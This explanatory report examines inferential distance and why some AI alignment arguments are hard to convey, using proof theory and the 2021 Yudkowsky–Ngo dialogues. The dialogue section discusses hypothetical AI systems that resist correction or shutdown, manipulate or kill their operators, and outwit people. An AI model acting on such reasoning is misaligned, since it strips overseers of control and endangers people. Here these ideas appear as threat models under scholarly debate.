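# Inferential distance and hard-to-convey arguments in AI alignment

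## What is inferential distance, and when does it make an argument illegible?

Inferential distance is the number of concepts and reasoning steps a listener must learn before they can understand and judge an argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the idea in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), a blog post about why scientists so often fail to explain themselves to the public. The term has since become common in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Some alignment researchers say their most important views rest on so many unfamiliar concepts and results that no short statement can convey them. They may be right, but a person with a weak argument can say the same thing. Funders, policymakers and other researchers often have to decide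 how far to trust such reasoning without having mastered it. This report calls anyone in that position an "evaluator".

### How explanations fall short

On Yudkowsky's account, a clear argument starts from something the audience already knows or accepts and supplies every step from there to the conclusion. Speakers usually realise that they need to give some background, but they go back only one step. If the audience needs two or more, the speaker's opening sentence depends on a claim the audience has never heard defended. Listeners, in turn, wrongly assume that a true claim would look true within one step, so when it doesn't, they look for the fault in the speaker.

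Yudkowsky gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution by saying that it is the simplest explanation. A physicist immediately sees why this matters, because physicists learn a history, from Newton to Einstein, that gives the phrase its weight. Someone who hasn't learned that history finds the remark only mildly interesting, but sees the biologist treat it as decisive. That listener naturally concludes that the biologist is infatuated with a theory and too arrogant to consider others. The biologist sees a seemingly crushing argument make no impression and decides that people outside science are idiots.

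Telling listeners about the gap doesn't help much. Yudkowsky warns that if they hear they are a dozen steps behind, they will just find the speaker condescending. He jokes at the end that nobody could explain the idea in a few words, although *SEQ RERUN: Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2011), a repost, opens with a serviceable three-sentence summary.

Some commenters on the post doubted the example. One wrote that a creationist may understand the biologist perfectly well and think that "God did it" is even simpler. Another replied that a theory's simplicity depends on how much information it contains, however short the sentence that states it, and that an all-powerful creator adds a great deal. If that reply is right, the creationist lacked a concept and had no way of noticing, because "simple" is an everyday word. Otherwise, the biologist's defenders have dismissed a real disagreement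 as a lack of background.

### Distance depends on the listener and on the claim

*An intuitive explanation of inferential distance* (Acton, 2017) describes a person's beliefs as a network in which each belief depends on others beneath it. In its example, one character wants to convince another that apples grow on trees, but discovers that the other has never heard of trees. The first character must explain what trees are before making the original point, so the inferential distance is two steps rather than the one it seemed to be.

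The biologist's claim works the same way. Suppose a listener needs six concepts to judge whether "evolution is the simplest explanation" is a strong reason to believe in evolution. The list below is illustrative, and someone else would divide the material differently.

| Concept | Rests on | Physicist with no biology | Cattle breeder | Newcomer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small heritable differences arise in each generation | – | lacks | has | lacks |
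| 2. Traits spread when their carriers leave more offspring | 1 | lacks | has | lacks |
| 3. A theory earns support through its predictions | – | has | lacks | lacks |
| 4. Several theories can fit the same observations | 3 | has | lacks | lacks |
| 5. A theory is simpler when it has to assume less | – | has | lacks | lacks |
| 6. Of the theories that fit, the simpler deserves more belief | 4, 5 | has | lacks | lacks |
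| Missing concepts | | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A talk that explains the two concepts the physicist lacks will still leave the newcomer without four of the concepts they need, and unaware of which four. The ranking also changes with the claim. "Careful mating can rid a herd of horns" depends only on concepts 1 and 2, so the breeder can judge it immediately, while the physicist and the newcomer are equally far from understanding it.

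Counting concepts is a crude measure, because one idea may take a minute to learn and another a whole term. It also ignores conflicting beliefs the listener already holds. Acton thinks that filling a gap is often much easier than displacing a rival belief. His second character, for example, denies that trees exist and calls the apple tree in front of them an unusually large fern. A creationist who has mastered all six concepts and still rejects the conclusion disagrees with the biologist, but there is no inferential distance between them.

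### Why people expect short distances

Yudkowsky explains the habit through evolution. Our ancestors lived in hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, without writing, and he argues that everyone in a band shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis only had to say where it was, because the others already knew what an oasis was and why they needed water. Explaining something almost never took more than one new concept, so a person who made claims with no visible support really was a liar or an idiot, and people still react as if that were true.

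Evidence from living foragers fits only part of this hypothesis. In *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society*, Jang and Redhead (2025) asked all 132 inhabitants of a BaYaka village in the Republic of the Congo with whom they shared food locations and with whom they shared foraging skills. From the answers, they estimated 689 links for food locations, 45% of which ran in both directions, and 408 links for skills, only 8% of which did, since skills passed mainly from older people to younger ones. The oasis example therefore illustrates how foragers share locations, but it is a poor guide to the rest of their knowledge.

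Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, give more reason to doubt the premise. They argue that hunter-gatherers divide cultural knowledge among specialised individuals and live in networks much wider than one camp, with families moving camp every 16 days on average. Foraging also takes detailed knowledge of plants, animal behaviour, weather and toolmaking, as *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* points out, and adults had to deal with children who didn't have it yet. It seems likely, then, that our ancestors met people with different background knowledge all the time. A weaker version of Yudkowsky's account could still be right, because living foragers are an imperfect guide to ancient ones, and even an expert honey collector is nowhere near a hundred inferential steps from the neighbours.

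The habit may not need an evolutionary explanation. People misjudge how long all sorts of tasks will take, and explaining an idea is one of those tasks. Students surveyed by Buehler and colleagues (1994) said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* reports experiments in which people's own knowledge distorted their guesses about what novices know. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post noted that listeners have a sensible defence against humbug in refusing to accept a claim until someone has laid out the steps. None of this work shows which of the rival explanations is right, but all of them give us reason to expect that speakers will tend to explain too little and fail to notice.

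### Legible and illegible arguments

The word "legible" in these discussions comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* describes how governments reorganise societies so that officials can read them. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Scott describes the British survey of Ireland in the 1830s, which recorded Bun na hAbhann, Gaelic for "mouth of the river", as Burnfoot. The old name was clear to residents but obscure to the surveyors. DRMacIver's *Legibility as a relationship* (2020) argues more generally that whether something is legible depends on who is trying to read it. Alignment writers also use the word in this relative way. For example, Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) sorts problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can understand them.

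An argument is illegible when a given audience cannot judge its merit from what it has heard. A legible argument can still be wrong. *Epistemic Legibility* (2022) illustrates this with an invented figure for England's GDP in 1700, which cites a specific method and set of tax records. The figure is nonsense, but a reader could find that out by checking them. The claim "Historically, England was rich" may well be true, but it gives the reader nothing to check.

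There are at least five reasons why an argument may be illegible, and only missing concepts amount to inferential distance.

- Missing concepts: the argument uses ideas that the listener doesn't have. Teaching can fix this, at a cost that rises with the number of ideas.
- Tacit knowledge, meaning skill or judgement that its holder cannot fully put into words. Jang and Redhead note that hunting and honey collecting take years to master. Someone who understood every word of a honey collector's advice could still be unable to tell whether it was good.
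- Secrecy: the speaker has grounds and withholds them, as a company may do with unpublished test results.
- Poor writing or speaking. Steven Pinker, in a passage that *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) reproduces, remembers an eminent biologist who addressed a general audience as if it consisted of molecular biologists and lost everyone in the room. A better speaker could presumably have got something across about the same discovery.
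- The absence of a good argument. Some speakers know that they have none: *The Incomprehensibility Bluff* describes people who are deliberately unintelligible so that the audience will think them cleverer than they are. Others have impressed themselves as well.

All five can look alike to an outsider. Early in the covid pandemic, the American CDC and the World Health Organization maintained that the virus could not be "airborne" because its particles were larger than 5 microns. *Epistemic Legibility* describes a search for the reasoning behind this claim in February 2021 that found nothing. As far as the public could tell, the agencies might have been using a concept that laypeople lacked, relying on unreleased data, or explaining themselves badly. The first was true to some extent, since in virology "airborne" meant able to stay in the air indefinitely. A researcher eventually spent dozens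 to hundreds of hours tracing the 5-micron figure and concluded that it probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most pathogens do. The claim had been weak all along, but establishing that took far more work than most readers had time for.

One commenter on *The Incomprehensibility Bluff*, who had worked with data scientists, thought that bluffers give a small minority of baffling presentations and that most come from honest people who find it hard to translate their ideas. That seems plausible for an office, but it is less reassuring when the speaker wants money or influence, because a bluffer then has more to gain.

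### The evaluator's problem

*Epistemic Legibility* sorts written works into four groups by whether they are true or false and whether they are legible or illegible. A similar table describes an evaluator's position, with columns for whether that evaluator can follow the work.

| | The evaluator follows the argument | The evaluator does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Accepts the conclusion for good reasons | Hears a confident person say something impenetrable, and may dismiss a truth |
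| Weak argument | Finds the flaw | Hears a confident person say something impenetrable, and may fund a mistake |

A sound argument and a weak one feel the same to an evaluator who can't follow them. According to *The Incomprehensibility Bluff*, people in this position look to the speaker's qualifications, social standing, confidence and speed in answering questions, but a bluffer may have all of these. Rebuttal is also harder, because an evaluator who can't see the grounds for a claim has to imagine and answer every possible ground instead of attacking the actual ones.

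A speaker can answer an evaluator's objection by saying that the evaluator lacks the background to see why the objection fails. This is the missing-context reply. For example, a Mormon reader commented on Yudkowsky's post that they were tired of being asked whether good people get their own planet after death. The reader saw at least three huge problems with the question, and wished they could say that the inferential distance was too great for an immediate answer and then start from the underlying doctrine.

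That reader was surely right that most people who ask about the planet know little Mormon theology. But a missing-context reply claims both that the objector lacks some background and that this background would defeat the objection. An evaluator can quickly confirm that they lack the background, but they need to know whether it would answer the objection. Their ignorance isn't evidence either way, since outsiders lack the background to both quantum chemistry and astrology.

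The problem is acute in alignment because many of the field's claims are about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers can only partly test those claims on existing models, so an evaluator who cannot follow the reasoning often has no decisive experiment to rely on instead.

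## Can a sound argument be impossible to state briefly?

People who complain that an argument is too long may mean any of three lengths. The first is the length of the conclusion, which is nearly always short. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fit theirs into the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second is the length of the justification, the steps that lead from what the listener already accepts to the conclusion. The third is the time the listener needs to learn the concepts used in those steps. A biologist can say in one sentence that evolution is the simplest explanation and justify the claim to a physicist in a few minutes, but a newcomer might need weeks to learn why simplicity counts for so much.

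Researchers who say that a view cannot be stated briefly can usually state it in a few words. They mean that they cannot justify it briefly or teach its concepts quickly. Mathematics is a good place to examine this because a formal proof is a finite string of symbols, and logicians can measure exactly how much shorter added background makes it.

### What lemmas save

A lemma is an intermediate result that a mathematician proves once and then uses as a single step. Suppose a theory consists of 21 lemmas, each with a one-page proof, and every proof after the first cites the previous lemma twice. The whole theory takes 21 pages.

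Now suppose we write out the proof of the last lemma, copying in the full proof of each earlier lemma wherever it is needed instead of citing it. The proof of lemma 21 contains two copies of the proof of lemma 20, each of which contains two copies of the proof of lemma 19, and so on down. The proof of lemma 1 appears $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 times, and the whole proof is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + $2^{20}$ = 2,097,151 pages long. At ten minutes a page, the version with lemmas takes three and a half hours to read, while the written-out version takes about 120 years of eight-hour days.

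| Listener | What they have to read | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Already knows lemma 20 | The proof of lemma 21 | 1 |
| Already knows lemma 10 | The proofs of lemmas 11 to 21 | 11 |
| Knows none of the lemmas | All 21 proofs | 21 |
| Refuses to use lemmas | Every proof, copied out at each use | 2,097,151 |

The saving comes from reusing lemmas. If each proof cited the previous lemma only once, the version without lemmas would have the same 21 pages. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured reuse in mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs written mostly by humans. About 74% of the intermediate claims inside those proofs are used only once, so they organise a proof without shortening it. But some mathlib proofs would become $2^{300}$ to $2^{450}$ times larger without their intermediate claims, and even $2^{300}$ has 91 digits. Listing many background results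 therefore doesn't show that they shorten an argument, because that depends on how often the argument uses each one.

### Gentzen's theorem and its price

Logicians call the use of a lemma a "cut", and write the rule for it like this:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash A \qquad \Delta, A \vdash C}{\Gamma, \Delta \vdash C}$$

If the assumptions Γ prove a lemma A, and the assumptions Δ together with A prove C, then Γ and Δ together prove C, and A does not appear in the result.

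Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that, in standard systems of logic, lemmas are never necessary. A mechanical procedure, cut elimination, turns any proof that uses them into one that doesn't. Carbone and Semmes explain the procedure in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*. Suppose a proof establishes A once and then uses it to derive both B and C. The procedure replaces the single cut (the step that brings in the lemma A) with two, one on the way to B and one on the way to C, each with its own copy of the proof of A. It then pushes the cuts further up the proof, copying as it goes, until they reach the axioms and disappear.

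Every formula in a proof without cuts is a piece of the final statement, apart from the particular terms that fill in for "all x" or "some x", so nothing in the proof is more general than the result. A listener who wants an argument stated only in the terms of its conclusion is in effect asking for such a proof. Gentzen's theorem guarantees that one exists, but that proof may be far too long to read.

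A simple example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that if n + 1 balls go into n boxes, some box holds at least two. When this is written for each n in propositional logic, which has no "for all" or "there exists", the shortest proofs with cuts grow only polynomially with n, while the shortest without cuts grow exponentially. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov found much larger gaps in richer logic. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) restates Orevkov's result, which concerns a sequence of theorems numbered by i. An "elementary" function of i bounds the size of their shortest proofs with cuts, but no elementary function bounds the size of their shortest proofs without cuts. An elementary function grows no faster than some tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as $2^{2^i}$ or $2^{2^{2^i}}$, so the proofs without cuts outgrow every such tower. The 21 lemmas only reach a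 single exponential.

George Boolos's 1984 paper *Don't eliminate cut* illustrates this with an inference whose derivation fits on a few pages if lemmas are allowed but, as Aryal puts it, could not be written down in the physical universe without them.

### When the missing piece is a concept

In these examples, the listener could have understood each lemma before hearing the proof. *Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021), an introductory course in proof theory, describes the case where the lemmas involve abstract concepts but the theorem is concrete as more interesting. Carbone and Semmes describe a proof by the logician Robert Solovay that relies almost entirely on new concepts.

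We call a number "feasible" if we can build it from 0 by adding 1, and by adding or multiplying numbers that are already feasible. Solovay's method can show that a tower of seven 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) is feasible. The obvious way is to start from 2 and keep squaring, but that takes about $2^{65{,}536}$ steps, a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

1. Call x a "level-1" number if raising any feasible number to the power x gives a feasible number. The number 2 is level 1, because z² is just z times z.
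2. The product of two level-1 numbers is also level 1, because raising z to the power x and the result to the power y is the same as raising z to the power xy.
3. Call x a "level-2" number if raising any level-1 number to the power x gives a level-1 number. The same reasoning shows that 2 is level 2, and we can define levels 3 to 6 in the same way.
4. Since 2 is both level 6 and level 5, 2² is level 5. Since 2 is also level 4, 2 to the power of 2² is level 4. Each step down adds another 2 to the tower, so a tower of seven 2s is feasible.

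The number of lines grows only in proportion to the number of levels. Each definition fits on a single line, but a listener can't judge whether 2 is a level-6 number until they have worked through the five levels below. They spend most of their effort learning the concepts and very little reading the proof.

A mathematician can sometimes rewrite a proof so that it no longer uses unfamiliar concepts. Furstenberg and Weiss used abstract methods from the study of dynamical systems to find an elegant proof of a theorem about arithmetic progressions. According to Carbone and Semmes, Jean-Yves Girard applied cut elimination to that proof and recovered an elementary argument about combinations of numbers. Readers who know nothing about dynamical systems can use this argument to check the theorem, although it is longer than the original proof.

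### When the missing piece is an assumption

Stronger assumptions can shorten proofs too, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1936. An example is the sentence "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros. If the axioms are consistent, they prove the sentence, since one could check every shorter string of symbols and find that none is a proof. But the shortest proof has at least a googolplex symbols. Adding the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent allows a proof of ordinary length. Gödel's speed-up theorem generalises this. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of length $n$ in the stronger system, while its shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than $f(n)$.

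However, the extra assumption is not a lemma, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent). Nobody can lead a listener to the assumption step by step from the axioms alone. A listener who understands the assumption but rejects it disagrees with the speaker, just like the creationist who has mastered all six concepts.

### What carries over to ordinary arguments

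In the strict sense, a sound argument can be impossible to state briefly, because some short logical truths have no short proof, even with lemmas. Carbone and Semmes explain that if every logical truth of up to n symbols is given its shortest proof, the length of the longest of these proofs grows faster than any computable function of n. If a computable function did bound that length, a program could decide whether any statement was a logical truth by searching every proof up to the bound, and logicians have shown that no program can do that.

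But no alignment researcher has a proof of that kind. Anyone who understands a long argument learned it or worked it out within one career, in pieces small enough for a human mind, and other people can presumably learn the same pieces. In the table above, the newcomer needs 21 pages, and only someone who refuses to use lemmas needs two million. Length alone makes an argument slow and laborious to convey, but not impossible. The time required may still keep the argument from getting across in practice, since an official with ten minutes to spare can read only one of the 21 pages.

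Ordinary arguments also lack two guarantees that formal proofs have. The first is that every lemma is true if the axioms are. In mathlib, a small program called a kernel checks each step of a proof, but no such program exists for claims about future AI. Lemmas also hide how much depends on them. If lemma 1 were false, the 21-page version would cite it only twice, but the written-out version would contain the mistake 1,048,576 times.

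The other guarantee is that a lemma keeps its meaning. In the cut rule, the A that one proof establishes has to be exactly the A that the other proof uses. In ordinary prose, the same word can stand for different claims. Some alignment writers use "Goodhart" for the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a goal. Others mean the much stronger claim that the objectives people state and the ones they intend will diverge dangerously in the limit. A writer could defend the maxim and later rely on the stronger claim, and an insider long used to the word might well not notice.

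### Conditional summaries

A speaker can shorten an argument without hiding its structure by stating it as a conditional: "If you grant these five claims, the conclusion follows." This is the right-hand premise of the cut rule, which derives C from A and leaves the proof of A for later. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* requires speakers to start from what the audience already accepts, but with a conditional summary the audience only has to suppose that the claims are true.

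American and international health agencies could have summarised their early claim about covid like this:

1. The virus travels in particles larger than 5 microns.
2. Particles of that size fall out of the air quickly.
3. A virus whose particles fall out of the air quickly is not airborne.

A reader with no medical training can see that the conclusion, "the virus is not airborne", follows from the claims, and can ask where the 5-micron figure in the second claim came from. That was the right question, and with a conditional summary outsiders could at least have known to ask it. They could also have been more confident in some claims than in others, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole argument.

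The method fails in the same example because virologists used "airborne" in a narrow sense, while most people would take it to mean that you can catch the virus by breathing. An outsider could grant all three claims and still reach a conclusion that nobody had argued for, without knowing that they were missing a concept. Someone asked to grant that 2 is one of Solovay's level-6 numbers would know they were missing one, but still couldn't do anything useful with the claim. The summary would have to teach the concept first, and then it would no longer be short.

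Tacit knowledge, a term coined by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, causes a different problem. An experienced researcher may believe that a certain kind of proposal always fails, after watching many fail in ways they can't fully describe. That claim is easy to understand, and anyone can grant it for the sake of argument. But if a listener asks for the justification, the researcher can't supply all of it, however patient they both are. The conditional summary is still useful because it shows which claim rests on personal judgement, so an evaluator can look for other evidence about how good that judgement is.

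An arguer can also cheat by packing the whole dispute into one of the claims. "If you grant that advanced AI will be uncontrollable, we should not build it" has a clear structure, but most people who reject the conclusion would dispute the premise rather than the inference. A useful summary divides the argument at the points where informed people disagree.

### How much distance could better writing remove?

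Some arguments are long only because nobody has tried hard enough to shorten them. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compare reaching the frontier of a subject to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. Researchers tend to regard the climb as a rite of passage, but Olah and Carter think that good tutorials, textbooks and notation could make it massively easier. They call the accumulated work of explanation that nobody has done "research debt", and include in it ideas that people have never fully digested, or have digested only in private because the results are hard to publish. Researchers can easily mistake these privately digested ideas for tacit knowledge, because an idea they have never written down may seem impossible to put into words.

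Mathematics offers some evidence that editing matters. Aryal calculated how much an author could shorten each proof by proving every repeated piece once and reusing it, then measured what share of this saving the author had achieved. The share was 73% in mathlib, where other contributors review and rewrite proofs before accepting them, and 31% in a library of AI-written proofs from OpenAI. Some of the gap comes from automated tools that generate long passages, but among proofs that don't use them, the share was still 86% in mathlib and 55% in the OpenAI library. The comparison is imperfect because the two libraries cover different mathematics and serve different purposes, but it shows that correct arguments can vary greatly in how much of their length is necessary.

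Adding more intermediate claims can make an argument longer. Aryal calculates that naming a result with a p-step proof, used u times, shortens the whole only if (u − 1)p > u + 1. A ten-step result is therefore worth naming only if it is used at least twice. In the OpenAI library, 40% of proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. Coining a technical term for every idea probably also gives readers more to work through, although a name can help them find their way around an argument even when it saves no space.

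*No, You Need to Write Clearer* (NicholasKross, 2023) argues that alignment writers are responsible for making themselves understood. Biologists share basic assumptions and can send a newcomer to a textbook, but alignment researchers have no such agreement. Even people who have read the same introductory essays draw incompatible conclusions from them. Telling objectors that they lack context is therefore a weaker reply in alignment than in biology, because there may be no settled context for them to learn. The post recommends writing down the steps that seem too obvious to mention, explaining each idea in several ways, and setting out arguments as explicit syllogisms. In later notes, NicholasKross admitted that the post itself had problems with clarity. He also sensibly added that unclear writing doesn't make an idea false, and that clarity matters less in a small group that already shares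 its assumptions.

One commenter objected that clear writing takes a lot of work, and that researchers often do better to write for colleagues who share their premises and accept that others won't follow. The objection has some merit. Olah and Carter think that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, and they don't believe researchers can hand the work to people with less skill. In their experience, most good researchers neglect this work because it takes energy away from new results, and only rarely because they want their research to look difficult.

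Their simple model of effort helps show when the objection succeeds. If a writer spends effort a on an explanation and each of N readers spends effort b on understanding it, the total is a + bN. Twenty extra hours of writing that save each reader half an hour reduce the total once there are more than 40 readers. A note to five collaborators has too few readers to justify those hours, but an argument that AI may kill everyone needs far more than 40 people to understand it. Because the writer puts in the twenty hours and the readers get the benefit, researchers will often explain too little even when explaining more would save time overall.

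## Which alignment views are said to be too deep to explain quickly?

The best-known case in alignment is Yudkowsky's, whose views proved hard to convey despite the years he had spent writing blog posts about how minds work. In September 2021, he said that his readers had mostly absorbed a vague spirit of how to reason and had missed the principles he was trying to teach. He was talking to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, in the first of several long text conversations that Soares moderated. The transcripts are close to complete, so they show in detail what happened when someone tried to convey such views to a patient and well-informed listener.

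The conversations kept returning to three connected views that Yudkowsky found hard to get across.

- Consequentialism. Philosophers use this word for a family of moral theories, but Yudkowsky uses it for selecting actions by the outcomes they lead to, whether or not the agent thinks in those terms. He believes that an AI able to solve hard enough problems will work this way by default.
- Expected utility. To find the expected utility of an option, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Yudkowsky believes that capable minds roughly choose the option with the highest total, even if they never do the sum.
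- The unnaturalness of corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky thinks this runs against the structure of anything that is good at getting results.

He asked readers not to describe any of his points as his main one, because what he argues depends on where the listener gets stuck. The list therefore partly reflects what Ngo, and people who thought like him, doubted in 2021.

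### Science without goals

Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult, but he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he thought weaker AI systems might do most of the alignment research first. That would only be safe if an AI could be excellent at research without pursuing goals of its own in the world, and Ngo thought it could. Systems trained mainly to make predictions might come to understand the world better than people do while remaining much less "agentic". GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could already do various reasoning tasks but lost track of what it was doing over longer stretches. He added that evolution had optimised human brains for surviving and competing, and hardly at all for science, so it should be easier to build an AI with Einstein's skill at science than one equally skilled at taking over the world.

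Yudkowsky answered by analogy that nobody can train a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought that research and taking over the world also have more in common than people realise. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and then think up experiments, which is already a kind of planning because it means searching for actions whose consequences would tell the hypotheses apart.

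He was predicting only what developers would build first with methods like those of 2021. He said that his model of intelligence rules out very little in principle, and that an AI might well prove a difficult theorem by memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns. He also agreed that it would be safer to have an AI analyse data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran. But he doubted that any of the safer systems could do enough to stop someone else from building a dangerous one.

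When Ngo suggested looking at what science and taking over the world have in common, Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining it. He said he could barely get some people to see why scientists should report likelihood functions instead of p-values, and that the similarity between science and taking over the world was among the harder things that "defeat my abilities as an explainer".

Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to discuss the view anyway. Ngo pointed out that the brain's visual cortex recognises objects without pursuing a goal, and asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path to an outcome, so anything that selects good plans is doing consequentialist work. He asked Ngo to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. The machine would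 have no mind or desires, but it would be just as dangerous as an AI that wanted paperclips.

Ngo then described a system that writes plans for hypothetical situations, and asked whether that differed from an agent trying to achieve goals in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and such a system might be somewhat safer. But he said that if someone gave it a description of the real world as the hypothetical, it would become the dangerous kind of system without any change inside it. Ngo wondered whether training could at least push a system towards spending 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing microscopic machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators.

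By this point Ngo could summarize Yudkowsky's position well enough that Soares called the summary good and Yudkowsky corrected only one phrase. So Ngo had understood the conclusion within two sessions, but he still lacked a reason to believe it.

### Why Yudkowsky wanted to set homework

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent part of their second session on why the reasons were so hard to give. Yudkowsky compared his listeners to people trying to build a perpetual motion machine. If he talked them out of one design, they came back with a more complicated one, until the mistake was too complicated for them to follow the refutation. He thought they needed to see the general pattern, and he didn't think he could show it to them by talking.

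Yudkowsky retold a story from the physicist Richard Feynman, whose students had learned in class that a "medium with an index" polarises the light it reflects, but didn't realise that this applied to sunlight reflecting off water. He said that some children see that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1 and immediately understand that the order never matters in addition, while others need to see it with apples and then again with money. He remembered being young enough to think there might be some clever way of adding 3 to 5 and getting 7. He had also been slow to grasp optimisation. He had human intelligence and evolution as examples, but understood the general concept only when he worked out a third example for a time-travel story.

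This is a believable account of how people learn abstract ideas, and it suggests that the missing piece is partly a skill. However, it sets no limit on how much practice is enough. Yudkowsky thought he had an unusual talent in this area and that people without it would need many more exercises than he did, but he couldn't say which ones or how many. A listener who had done fifty exercises and still disagreed wouldn't know whether they had found a flaw or needed more practice.

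Ngo offered to stop being sceptical for a while and concentrate on learning, asked how Yudkowsky had come to his beliefs, and suggested explaining the same idea from many angles. In a later conversation, he asked Yudkowsky what a person's utility function is defined over. Yudkowsky said that to hold the concept of utility as he held it, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". He did sketch one possible set, in which Ngo would take agents whose choices supposedly don't fit expected utility, work out how to pump money from each of them, and repeat this a few dozen times.

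### One of the exercises

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay 1 dollar to swap what it holds for something it likes better. It starts with A and 10 dollars.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | Then holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | $10 |
| Swap A for C | It prefers C to A | C | $9 |
| Swap C for B | It prefers B to C | B | $8 |
| Swap B for A | It prefers A to B | A | $7 |

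In this money pump, the agent ends up with what it began with and is 3 dollars poorer. It made every trade willingly and will willingly repeat them.

Now try to describe the agent with a utility function, which gives each item a number so that preferred items have higher numbers. We would need

$$u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),$$

which makes u(A) greater than itself. No such numbers exist. An agent that does rank its options by a fixed set of numbers can never have circular preferences, so this pump can't touch it.

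Inconsistent probabilities also expose an agent to a money pump. If an agent thinks tomorrow has a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of staying dry, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way. Yudkowsky had both kinds of money pump in mind when he said that an agent loses money unless it gives possible futures consistent weights.

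The exercise assumes that someone is there to offer the trades and that the agent judges each offer separately. If the agent looked ahead, it would see where the first swap leads. The exercise also assumes that having A at the end is the same as having A at the start, but an agent that enjoys trading might think the three swaps were worth 3 dollars.

Ngo raised a related difficulty by imagining an agent that passes up money because of some high-level concept such as honour. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might see honour as something that helps the agent reach a destination, even if the agent has never thought of it that way. That may be true of honour, but an observer with this much freedom can find a utility function to fit any behaviour, including that of the agent in the table. We can use the claim that an agent maximises utility to predict what it will do only once we have settled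 which outcomes it values.

### From three lost dollars to a dangerous AI

The exercise takes a few minutes, but drawing a conclusion about trained AI systems from it requires a long argument with at least these steps.

1. An agent with circular preferences can lose money and get nothing for it. Few people dispute this, given the assumptions above.
2. An agent that nobody can exploit in any such way must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. **Contested.**
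3. Training on hard problems removes exploitable inconsistencies, so capable AI systems will come close to maximising expected utility. **Contested.** Training only penalises the inconsistencies that cost the system something during training, and a system may never meet anyone who offers it the trades in the table.
4. The system will value outcomes in the wider world. **Contested.** Ngo thought that a mind could just as plausibly have something like obedience as its rough goal.
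5. The abilities that make it good at research will also make it good at outwitting people. **Contested.** This is the dispute about red and blue cars.
6. The outcomes it values will differ from the ones its developers intended. **Contested.** Yudkowsky argued that strong optimisation for a target instils things that merely go along with the target, much as evolution selected people for their genetic fitness without making them want to maximise it. Ngo replied that our ancestors couldn't have understood genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to point them at it.
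7. All this will happen before weaker systems can help people solve the problem. **Contested.** Ngo's original hope was that it wouldn't.

Besides money pumps, Yudkowsky drew on humans and natural selection, the two general optimisers that people can already study. Someone who did the homework of pumping money from a few dozen imaginary agents would become very good at step 1 of the list and might get a feel for step 2. But they would learn nothing about what training does to a neural network, which most of the later steps depend on.

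Even step 2 is disputed. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes it. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, a utility function can represent them. It doesn't show that an agent will lose anything by breaking those conditions. One condition, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

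An agent's preferences could lack completeness. Suppose it can't rank a week in Rome against a week by the sea, even if a dollar is added to the Rome trip. The agent isn't indifferent between the original trips, because then the extra dollar would make it prefer Rome. It does prefer Rome with the dollar to Rome without it. No utility function fits these preferences, because the sea trip would need the same number as both versions of the Rome trip, and those have different numbers.

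This agent looks exploitable. It might trade Rome plus a dollar for the sea, then trade the sea for Rome alone, and end up a dollar worse off. Thornley replies that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up Rome plus a dollar, it refuses Rome alone, so it loses nothing and still has no utility function.

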